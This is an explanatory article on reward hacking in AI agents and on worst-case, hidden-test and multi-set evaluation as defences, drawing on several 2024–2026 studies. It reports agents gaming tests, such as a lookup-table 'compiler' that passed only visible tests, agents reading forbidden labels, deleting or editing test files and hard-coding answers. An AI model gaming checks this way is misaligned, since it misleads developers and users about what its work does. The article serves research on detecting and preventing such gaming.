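# Worst-case and distributionally robust evaluation as a defence against reward hacking

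## What are reward hacking and worst-case evaluation?

Reward hacking occurs when optimising a measurable score raises the score while the thing it stands for gets worse or stays undone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also calls it "specification gaming". Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Worst-case evaluation is one proposed defence, in which developers judge a system by its lowest score over a stated set of tests, reasoning that a trick that works on one test will often fail on another.

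For example, a developer might ask an AI agent to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) and supply a suite of tests. The agent then revises its code until the tests pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks of this sort, and one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was actually a lookup table of the test inputs. Such a table can pass every test and still be useless on any program outside the suite.

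The *true reward* here is how well the compiler handles the programs people will actually give it. Nobody can measure that in full, so the developer uses the share of tests passed as a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the true reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, in this case what code to write next. The *reference policy* is the policy at the start of training, which later serves as the standard of comparison.

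A second suite of tests can expose reward hacking. In SpecBench, the visible tests check features one at a time, and a hidden suite tests the same features in combination. For a database task, the visible tests check the query commands SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The written specification already requires these combinations, so a sound implementation should pass both suites. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible suite minus the pass rate on the hidden one.

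The name is a little too strong, because an agent that honestly tried to build the database but left a bug in how joins and grouping interact produces the same gap as an agent that cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is more careful. It does not treat a failure on hidden tests as evidence of reward hacking by itself, and it counts only confirmed cheats, such as code that copies values out of the visible tests, as a share of the solutions that pass those tests. The difference may not matter much to someone about to ship the database, since the visible tests overstated its quality in both cases.

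*AI Finds A Way* sorts reward hacking into two broad, overlapping kinds. In the first, the score itself is flawed, as when a short list of tests stands in for all possible programs. In the second, the scoring is reasonable, but a bug or missing restriction in the environment lets the agent skip the task, for example by editing the test files. Adding test sets can expose a flawed score, but it doesn't help when the software that runs all of them is vulnerable, because one exploit then raises every score, including the lowest.

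### A formal criterion

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) identifies two problems with defining reward hacking as the proxy going up while the true reward goes down. First, the definition includes a system trained on the exact negative of the true reward. Nobody would say that this system hacked a proxy, because the score was never a reasonable proxy. Second, the definition sets no threshold for how bad the result must be, so it is unclear whether a mediocre result counts.

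Their answer to both is to define everything relative to a reference policy (they call it the base policy). Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the average reward $R$ that a policy $\pi$ collects, with later steps discounted. Write $\mu_\pi$ for the policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time it spends in each pair of state $s$ and action $a$. A score $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two correlate over the situations that the reference policy runs into:

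$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, optimised for such a proxy, ends with less true reward than the reference policy had:

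$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)$$

If this holds for a policy that is optimal for the proxy, the proxy is *hackable*.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under a reference policy modelled on human driving, the two rise together because faster traffic means shorter commutes. Cars trained only to maximise average speed learn to block the highway on-ramps. This raises the average because cars already on the highway move freely, but drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward falls from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands).

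The same thing happened in the other four environments. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin, the true reward fell from −72.6 to −599.0 (again in thousands). It fell from −12.26 to −29.57 in a simulated pandemic, and from 5.86 to 2.35 in a toy world where a robot waters tomatoes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences, it fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The "true reward" in that case was a larger and more robust reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it directly because it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

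The criterion is looser than an earlier one by Skalse and co-authors (2022), under which a proxy is safe from hacking only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the looser criterion, which seems right for practical work because hardly any real proxy could meet the strict one.

The threshold works less well when the reference policy is poor or very good. If it is poor, a trained system can meet the threshold while leaving most of the task undone. For example, an agent that couldn't write a working compiler before training does no worse by submitting a lookup table, so the inequality alone would not count this as reward hacking. This is why the definition at the start also covers an intended task that goes undone. If the reference policy is very good, a system can fall below the threshold and still be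 useful.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) set the line between benefit and harm at the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. They add that this line alone doesn't measure how severe a harm is, since a robot that knocks over a vase falls below it without causing a catastrophe. They also discuss a "worst-case value", which is the value that a capable and malicious agent would bring about. Worst-case evaluation, by contrast, refers to the lowest score across a specified set of tests and doesn't assume malice.

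### Scored, held-out and reserved sets

Since nobody can compute $J(\pi,R)$ for a real task, developers estimate it on test data. They usually use the holdout method, which splits the data into one part for training and another for testing. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, point out that practitioners usually test a model, change it in response to the result, and test again. A 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart called this "training on the testing data". The test scores influence the model even though it is never trained on the test items.

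When many candidate models are compared on a held-out set, some of the best one's lead is due to chance. The same effect appears in a cartoon that *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) uses as an illustration, in which jelly beans of different colours are tested for a link with acne. If enough colours are tested, one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck. With 20 colours, independent tests and no real link, at least one passes about 64% of the time.

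A *scored set* is any evaluation set whose results steer training, search or selection. A *held-out set* is one whose items stay out of training, but it is also a scored set if developers use it to choose among candidates. A *reserved set* is a held-out set that nobody has used to select anything, so it is the only kind that gives a clean test.

Competitions build in this separation. Netflix ran a contest from 2006 to 2009 to improve its film recommendations, and kept about three million ratings secret. It used half of them to score entries on a running leaderboard, so that half was a scored set even though no contestant saw the ratings. It used the other half to decide the winner.

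An experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used all three kinds of set. AI agents searched for training methods that would correct a particular fault in a language model, such as sycophancy or deception. The agents tried to raise the model's score on three to five benchmarks per fault. The experimenters used a further benchmark, which the agents never saw, to choose which of the leading methods went on to the final tests, and they acknowledge that this made it a validation set for that choice. The final tests included Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. Petri was a reserved set because nobody used it to select anything.

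The hidden benchmark was a clean test of the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard, because that method had been ranked on other scores. It was no longer a clean test of the method the experimenters chose, because they had used the benchmark to choose it. In later experiments in the same paper, the agents optimised Petri scores directly, so Petri became one of the scored sets.

### Four ways to combine several results

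With several sets in hand, developers still have to turn the results into one decision. Four rules cover most of what follows.

- The *average* is the sum of the scores divided by their number.
- The *minimum* is the lowest score, and the simplest worst-case objective.
- The *geometric mean of headroom closed* starts from the share of the possible improvement that a candidate achieves on each set, $h=(\text{score}-\text{baseline})/(\text{optimum}-\text{baseline})$. It multiplies these $n$ shares together and takes the $n$-th root. Chen and colleagues use it, and give a candidate zero if any set stays at or below its baseline.
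- The rule that *every set must improve* accepts a candidate only if it beats the baseline on each set.

Suppose the current system scores 50 out of 100 on each of three sets. Candidate A scores 90, 52 and 44, which closes 80%, 4% and −12% of the headroom. Candidate B scores 60, 58 and 56, which closes 20%, 16% and 12%.

| Rule | Candidate A | Candidate B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62 | 58 | A |
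| Minimum | 44 | 56 | B |
| Geometric mean of headroom closed | 0% | 15.7% | B |
| Every set must improve | fails | passes | B |

A's scores are what we would expect from a system that learned to game the first set. Its 40-point gain on that set outweighs its loss on the third when the scores are averaged.

The three rules that favour B can disagree about other candidates. A candidate C with scores of 98, 90 and 55 improves on every set and closes 42.5% of the headroom by the geometric mean. Most people would prefer it to B, but it loses to B by one point under the minimum. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated long videos, uses a geometric mean of scores because a minimum discards every improvement outside the weakest dimension. Its example compares scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both average 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. The geometric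 mean also gives more weight to small gains on low scores. In the second case, a small gain on the 0.05 raises it twenty times as much as an equal gain on the 1.

Each rule has a different weakness on real data. The minimum raw score can simply reflect whichever set is hardest for every system. Headroom corrects for that by measuring each set from its own baseline, but it magnifies noise near the ceiling: from a baseline of 95, a one-point gain by chance closes 20% of the gap to 100. The rule that every set must improve cannot rank the candidates that pass, and it gets stricter as sets are added. If noise makes a better system look worse on any one set one time in ten, and the errors are independent, the rule rejects that system 27% of the time with three sets and 65% with ten. To protect general ability, Chen and colleagues use a milder veto, rejecting a method only if its whole 95% confidence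 interval on some capability benchmark lies below the original model's.

The choice of rule may not matter much for ranking finished models. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, ranked 26 models by a harmonic mean, which weighs low scores even more heavily than a geometric one, and compared the alternatives. The average and the geometric mean gave almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.995. The minimum gave a slightly more different order, with correlations of 0.945 for texts of 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 0.988 for texts of a million.

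The rule used to combine scores can matter a great deal when a developer sets out to game a ranking. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 tasks, the median was 13 when models were ranked by average score and 22 when they were ranked by mean win rate, which counts how often a model beats its rivals but ignores by how much. They did not analyse ranking by minimum score, so we can't conclude from their results that a worst-case rule is the best one.

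### Where a worst-case rule can act

A worst-case rule can be part of the training objective, so that the system learns from its weakest result. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) trains a system to perform as well as possible on the least favourable distribution, or mix of cases, in a stated collection called the *uncertainty set*. An uncertainty set can also consist of reward functions, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies robust optimisation to proxies of the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues define.

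Developers can instead leave training alone and apply the rule when they decide whether to accept a new version. The geometric mean and the capability veto of Chen and colleagues both work this way. The system never learns from the rule directly, but the search for an acceptable candidate still favours versions that pass it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best score for each fault is too high because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

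Developers can also apply the worst-case rule only after training, as a measurement. Reporting the lowest score doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it may reveal some, and the score is easier to trust because the system hasn't been optimised to raise it. This advantage ends once developers send a system back for more training because its lowest score was bad. They are then using the measurement as an acceptance rule, and the set used to compute it has become a scored set.

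Sampling error aside, a system whose lowest average across three kinds of case is 56 will average at least 56 on any mixture of them. Candidate A's average of 62 holds only for an equal mixture. If 80% of the cases are of the third kind and the rest are split evenly, A averages 49.4, which is worse than the system it would replace. But the guarantee that a minimum offers covers only those three kinds of case. On a fourth kind the score could be anything, and optimisation tends to lead to cases that were not measured. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so records of human driving contain almost no examples of the behaviour that training on speed produced. The question for every method in this family is whether performance in the worst measured case helps predict performance in cases that developers did not measure.

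## Why can a single held-out evaluation set be gamed?

Keeping test items out of training stops a system from memorising the answers, but the score can still greatly overstate the system's ability, even if nobody has seen the answers. A developer may test many candidates and choose the one with the highest score, which may be partly luck. A system may exploit a flaw that the held-out set shares with the set it was optimised on. A developer may also train narrowly for the type of task the test is known to contain.

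### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose a developer has 150 candidate models and a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, and every candidate is only guessing. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but its measured score varies by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 3.5\text{ points}$$

About two candidates in three will score between 46.5% and 53.5%, but the developer looks at the top scorer. The highest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.65 standard errors above the centre, so the top scorer's expected score is about 59.4%. It looks about 9 points better than it is, even though the developer learned nothing from the test except the 150 scores. On 200 new questions, it would average 50% again.

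For $k$ candidates, the winner's expected lead is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which grows very slowly with $k$. The lead is about 5.4 points with 10 candidates and about 11.5 with 1,000. Test length has a stronger effect. Four times as many questions halve the lead, and with 20,000 questions the best of 150 guessers would lead by less than one point.

The example assumes that the candidates' errors are independent and that all the candidates are equally good, which is rarely true. Candidates from the same search tend to get the same questions right, and luck that they all share doesn't help any of them win. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's lead falls by half, to 4.7 points. If the errors are independent but the candidates' true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the winner leads by about 13 points, and roughly half of that lead is real. Choosing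 by held-out score is therefore still worthwhile, but the developer shouldn't report the winning score as an estimate of the winner's quality. An agent that uses each score to design its next attempt can inflate the result by more than in these examples.

One task in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) isolates this problem. Seven AI agents received a table of random numbers and had to predict labels that were coin flips. No rule connects the numbers to the labels, so an agent can consistently beat 50% only by fitting the particular labels in the public test set. In the smallest version, this set has 20 rows. The standard error of a score is then 11 percentage points, and the best of 150 random guessers would score about 29 points above its true accuracy.

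In this experiment, the public labels were in the agents' working files. The instructions allowed agents to use the labels only through the scoring program, but agents often read them directly to compare models. Two language models judged the results on this task by the same rule. One classed 11.7% as reward hacking and the other 21.0%, an average of 16.3%. These figures depend heavily on the rule, which did not count reading the labels as hacking if the final solution made no use of the leak and scored near 50% on a separate held-out set. Because agents could read the labels, the experiment doesn't show how far they would get from scores alone.

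### Flaws that both sets share

A longer test reduces errors due to chance, but it does nothing about errors in how the test was made. We can write the score of a candidate $c$ on a set of $n$ items as

$$\hat S(c)=T(c)+B(c)+\varepsilon_n(c)$$

Here $T(c)$ is the candidate's true quality, $B(c)$ is the number of points it gains or loses because of how the items were made, and $\varepsilon_n(c)$ is sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If a developer makes the scored set and the held-out set in the same way, $B(c)$ is the same in both. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels $T(c)$ and $B(c)$ and leaves only noise, so a candidate could owe its entire score to a flaw in the test and still show no gap.

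The other tasks that Prasad and colleagues built contain flaws of this kind. In one, every row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the number to predict is

$$y=\beta^\top x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

A model that uses only a row's features $x$ can learn $\beta^\top x$, but it cannot predict the offset $b_e$, which varies between entities in ways the features don't explain. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can easily estimate an entity's offset by averaging its past values. This lowers the error on the public test but doesn't help with entities that are absent from the training data.

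Prasad and colleagues could detect the shortcut because they put only new entities in their held-out set. If they had held out a random sample of rows from the existing entities, the lookup would have done as well on the hidden rows as on the public ones. The judges classed 82.5% of results on this task as reward hacking. Across the benchmark, the rate fell as the data grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000, but on this task it did not fall. Prasad and colleagues suggest that more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn, but that agents keep taking the shortcut if it is still the easiest way to get a high score.

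Visible and held-out tests can also share an omission. Zhao and colleagues, who built SpecBench, examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. Its developers had tested it on the GCC torture suite, a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, and it passed them all. But every program in the suite is valid C, and a compiler also has to reject invalid programs. SpecBench's hidden tests include 61 invalid programs, and the compiler accepted many of them, including one with a "break" statement outside any loop and one that passed three arguments to a function that takes two. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, and invalid programs accounted for almost all of the gap. Holding out 30% of the torture suite would not have revealed this flaw, and neither would adding ten thousand more valid programs.

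Held-out tasks can be too different from the training tasks as well as too similar. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents get better at business tasks with experience, pairs five training tasks with five held-out ones in the same simulated business. If the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, an agent may improve just by reusing a template. If the tasks have nothing in common, an agent that can learn may still fail to improve, because it had nothing useful to learn from them. The benchmark scatters individual rules across the training tasks and combines them in new ways in the test, much as the SpecBench hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately.

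### Training narrowly for a known type of task

A held-out score can mislead even when it isn't due to luck or to flaws in the questions. Suppose people need a system to do ten types of task equally often, and a benchmark covers three of them. Broad training would raise accuracy by 5 points on all ten. Narrow training, for the same money, would raise it by 15 points on the three that the benchmark covers and leave the other seven unchanged. The narrow system would gain more on the benchmark, but its average gain over all ten types would be only 4.5 points, compared with 5 for the broad system. The 15-point gain is real and would show up on new questions of the same three types, but it isn't evidence of improvement on the other seven.

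Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) named this practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from leaking test data and say it is not malpractice, because it only means using knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, but it does distort comparisons between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, newer models seem to get more accuracy than older ones from the same amount of computing power. When they adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend.

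*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and several versions that developers had trained further. When tested directly, the further-trained versions beat the original by 27% on average. That lead almost disappeared after a reinforcement-learning step that controlled for how familiar each model was with the task. One exception, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that stronger model's outputs), kept a consistent advantage. So an improvement on a known task isn't always due to familiarity alone, but we can't tell from an ordinary held-out score whether it is.

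Why would a developer train narrowly if broad ability is what people need? Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), model the decision as a game. There is a finite universe $F$ of tasks, and $f(\theta)$ is how well a model $\theta$ does on task $f$. This is its true average on the task, so luck plays no part. Society gives each task a weight $\mu(f)$, and the value of the model is

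$$u(\theta)=\sum_{f\in F}\mu(f)\,f(\theta)$$

The evaluator knows only some of the tasks in $F$. It announces how it will score models, and the developer then builds whichever model it expects to score highest.

Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves out part of $F$, there is some universe of tasks and weights in which the developer builds a worse model than it could have. The proof adds one heavily weighted, unpublished task that favours a different model from the one that does best on the published tasks. This is a worst-case result. In practice, training for the published tasks may also improve performance on the others, but the published score gives the developer no incentive to ensure this.

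Their proposed remedy is for the evaluator to pick one task at random after the developer has committed to a model. The developer's best response is then to do well on average over the tasks it thinks might come up. If $\tilde\pi$ is the probability that the developer assigns to each task, the value lost is at most

$$\max_\theta u(\theta)-u(\theta_M)\le 4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde\pi)$$

where $\theta_M$ is the developer's model and $B$ is the largest difference that any two models can show on one task. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 when the developer's expectations match society's weights to 1 when they don't overlap. The loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the guarantee says something only when the distance is below one quarter.

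Randomising which types of task appear is different from keeping the questions secret, because a developer who knows that a secret test consists of multiple-choice science questions will train for questions of that type. Randomisation works only if the developer is unsure which types of task will appear. It covers tasks that the evaluator has never thought of only if the developer wrongly believes that the evaluator might test them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on such beliefs, which cannot always be measured. They also show that developers become less uncertain as they see more rounds of results.

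They tested the idea in a simulation based on how 48 AI systems had answered 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. From these they estimated eight underlying skills, and they gave the simulated evaluator tasks that used only four of them. When the evaluator published its tasks, the resulting model's value stayed well below the optimum, no matter how many of those tasks the evaluator used. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough data came close to the optimum. The simulation gives every model a fixed budget of ability, so improving one skill must weaken others. Real training often improves several skills at once, in which case narrow training would do less harm than the simulation suggests.

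### What hidden tests show about coding agents

Hidden tests for code are useful for studying these problems because people can read the program afterwards and see why it passed or failed. SpecBench has the largest tasks of the three studies here, with reference programs of between 1,500 and 110,000 lines. An average task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and its reference program passes both suites, so the task is possible. Zhao and colleagues tested three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, inside search programs that made repeated attempts and used the visible score to decide which of them to keep or build on.

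Nearly every combination of agent and search method came close to a perfect visible score, but hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three search methods. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, but even the strongest model Zhao and colleagues tested had one. Newer models may have smaller gaps. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, though program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

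The lookup-table "compiler" shows how selection makes the problem worse. Codex built it by running the visible test programs through a real compiler and storing the results. The lookup table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program selected the lookup table over the genuine compiler because it compared them by visible score.

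More search did not reliably help. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the real goal was to train whole AI models faster. The share of tasks with a visible speed-up but no real one rose from 26% after 10 steps of search to 58% after 100.

When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They attribute the rise to the agent's difficulty in meeting conflicting demands in tightly connected code. They conclude that extra tests help when an agent can do the work and lacks only the feedback. Each result comes from a single task, and the database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each test is worth about 9 points.

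Deliberate cheating was rare. A more typical failure was a database that scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for joining tables and grouping rows. Each part worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues count this failure in their reward hacking gap, although they say the agent did not deliberately hack anything.

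In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined how often a gap corresponds to actual cheating by comparing three ways of detecting it. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and put each agent in a folder where it could read and edit the test files. They held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, as hidden tests, asked language models to judge the finished code, and checked whether the agent had altered the test files. A person reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

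Of 462 submissions from Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, 14 passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. The reviewers classed seven of these as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning code that gets many cases right without solving the general problem. The other four were legitimate attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an edge case. These four were false positives, and each failed only one hidden test.

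The hidden tests also missed some bad code. Three heuristics by Claude Code passed both suites because the test cases for the problem were poorly distributed. Such a heuristic might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones, which works if 0 is the right answer for most of the large inputs in the tests. The hidden cases were a random sample of the same collection, so they were poorly distributed too. In other runs, Claude Code hard-coded the answers to a few tests and still failed some of the visible ones. A check that flags only programs that pass the visible suite and fail the hidden one would miss these.

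The file check flagged only Gemini CLI, which deleted the test script in a few runs and modified it in one, although its solution was correct every time. The language-model judges came closest to the human verdicts. On 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which the reviewers considered hacks, GPT-5 wrongly flagged three submissions and missed two hacks. Both missed hacks came from a problem with a faulty test case. Gabor and colleagues did not review every submission that all the methods had passed, so there may be hacks that nobody found. They also warn that contest programs are short. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a GPT-5 judge on more complex tasks, its false-positive rate was 4.6%, compared with 1% here.

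*Countdown-Code* includes a case in which a gap does prove hacking. A model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses several given numbers to reach a target. It can edit both its answer file and the test file, and the researchers check the arithmetic separately. The original test accepts only correct answers, so a model can pass with a wrong one only by tampering with a file, for example by making the test always return "True" or by changing the target.

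In the same study, the researchers selected training data by collecting worked solutions from a stronger model and keeping the 15,599 that passed the visible test. About 1.2% of these were cheats. After training on these solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on more than 96% of problems in the final evaluation. When they removed the cheats before training, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

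That certainty disappears with ordinary programming problems. To see whether the cheating carried over, the researchers used two standard sets of coding problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, showed the model up to three tests for each problem, and hid the rest. One task was to find the largest divisor of a number that is smaller than the number itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and the model wrote a function that always returns 1. Another was to add up the time covered by a series of intervals. The model's program handled overlapping intervals incorrectly, but none of the visible tests contained an overlap. Both programs passed the visible tests without solving the general problem, but only the first is a hack.

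The study uses a language model that sees the code and both sets of tests to separate the two kinds of failure. Among the solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible HumanEval tests, this classifier labelled 41% as cheats, up from 4% before training. The 41% is approximate, because the classifier's agreement with human reviewers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

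The following table collects the main ways in which a gap can be right or wrong about hacking in these three studies.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Result of treating a gap as hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | Correct detection |
| Honest code that is slow or misses an edge case | Passes all | Fails one | False positive |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | False positive, if hacking must be deliberate |
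| Heuristic that suits a poor choice of test cases | Passes all | Passes all | False negative |
| Hard-coded answers to some visible tests | Fails some | Makes no difference | False negative |

### What a gap can establish

Small gaps mean little, because both scores contain noise. For suites of the average SpecBench size, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, assuming that the tests are random samples and that the program would pass 90% of either kind in the long run. Honest work often shows a small gap too. In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, 69% of the classification runs that the judges considered clean did slightly worse on the held-out set. The median drop was 0.5 points for clean runs and 25 points for hacked ones. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had seen the held-out scores when they decided which runs were clean.

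A large gap establishes that the visible score overstates how well the program handles whatever the hidden tests cover, but not why. To find out whether an agent cheated, someone has to read the code or the record of what the agent did, or set up the environment so that cheating leaves a trace.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, took the last approach. They planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and had software record whenever an agent used one. Twelve models cheated in 17.2% of runs on average, where a run was three games in a row. The rate was 12.7% for the hidden solution and 34.8% for planted bugs in a game's code. Recording cheating directly removes the need to infer it from scores, but Roth and colleagues can count only the hacks they thought to plant.

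A developer can conclude less from the absence of a gap between visible and hidden test scores than from its presence. A program that doesn't work at all can have a gap of zero because it fails both suites. If both scores are high and the hidden tests are new, the developer can at least rule out a table of memorised answers to the visible tests. But the scores would be just as close if both suites were made with the same flaw, or if training had targeted the one type of task that both contain. Detecting those problems requires a test set built differently, such as the invalid programs that Zhao and colleagues gave to a compiler that had passed every valid one.

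## Does requiring improvement on several evaluation sets reduce gaming?

If developers accept a change only when it improves the score on every one of several evaluation sets, the changes they accept are more likely to be real improvements. How much more likely depends partly on the noise in each set, but mostly on whether the sets share flaws.

### The arithmetic of the rule

Suppose a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one on five sets, and the noise in each comparison is independent of the others. If the change has no real effect, the new version looks better on any one set half the time, and on all five only $(1/2)^5$ of the time, or once in 32. If the change has a true gain of $\delta_i$ standard errors on set $i$, it passes with probability

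$$P(\text{pass})=\prod_{i=1}^{5}\Phi(\delta_i)$$

where $\Phi(\delta)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies less than $\delta$ standard errors above its centre. A true gain of one standard error shows up on a given set 84% of the time, but on all five only 42% of the time. The rule therefore throws away more than half of the modest improvements that it sees.

A developer could instead average the five results and require a rise large enough that a worthless change still passes only once in 32 times. The table compares the two rules at this false-alarm rate.

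| True effect, in standard errors | Passes if all five sets must improve | Passes on the average |
|---|---|---|
| None on any set | 3% | 3% |
| +1 on every set | 42% | 65% |
| +2 on every set | 89% | 99.5% |
| +10 on one set, none on the others | 6% | 99.5% |
| +10 on one set, −1 on the others | 0.06% | 79% |
| +3 on every set, from a flaw they share | 99% | Almost always |

Averaging is better at detecting a small, evenly spread gain, but it gives the same result for a gain of two standard errors on every set as for a gain of ten on a single set. The rule that every set must improve accepts the even gain 89% of the time and the concentrated gain 6% of the time. This difference is a reason to use the rule against gaming, because a system that has learned to exploit one set will usually improve unevenly.

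The rule gives no protection in the last row, where all five sets reward the same wrong behaviour. A change that exploits this behaviour passes nearly every time, and the five agreeing results mislead the developer. The scores can also share noise if developers train the candidate only once, because a lucky training run may raise all five together. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a worthless training method passes one time in six, compared with one in 32 when the errors are independent.

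The chance of accepting a worthless candidate also rises when developers try many. Among 150 worthless candidates, about 19 would improve on all of three sets by luck, and about five would improve on all of five sets. So after a long search, the rule needs to be combined with a larger required margin or a test not used during the search.

### Ten faults with several benchmarks each

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a large experiment built around this idea, in which AI agents searched for ways to correct faults in language models. For each of ten faults, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, wrote a short paper describing its method before it had any results, and then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained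 model.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted and saw their score on each, but never saw the test questions. The rules also barred them from training on benchmark data or on text written by a stronger model. Their target was the geometric mean of headroom closed, which requires improvement on every set and ranks the methods that achieve it.

| Fault | What the model does | Headroom closed by the best method |
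|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it treats as false elsewhere, when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that is disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
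| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These scores are from the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. On the hidden benchmark for each fault, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model in all ten cases. If the methods had no real effect there, the chance of this happening by luck would be about 1 in 1,024.

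The methods the experimenters chose using this benchmark also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In the Petri audits, which were reserved for the final test, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Another language model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 by its worst behaviour, so several good answers could not make up for a bad one.

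Chen and colleagues required the benchmarks for each fault to differ from one another in at least one respect, such as subject matter, scoring method or how the data were made. The jailbreak benchmarks disguise harmful requests with a string of adversarial text, a role-playing persona or rewording. But the three deception benchmarks are all parts of one test, MASK, so a mistake in how MASK defines or scores lying could affect all three.

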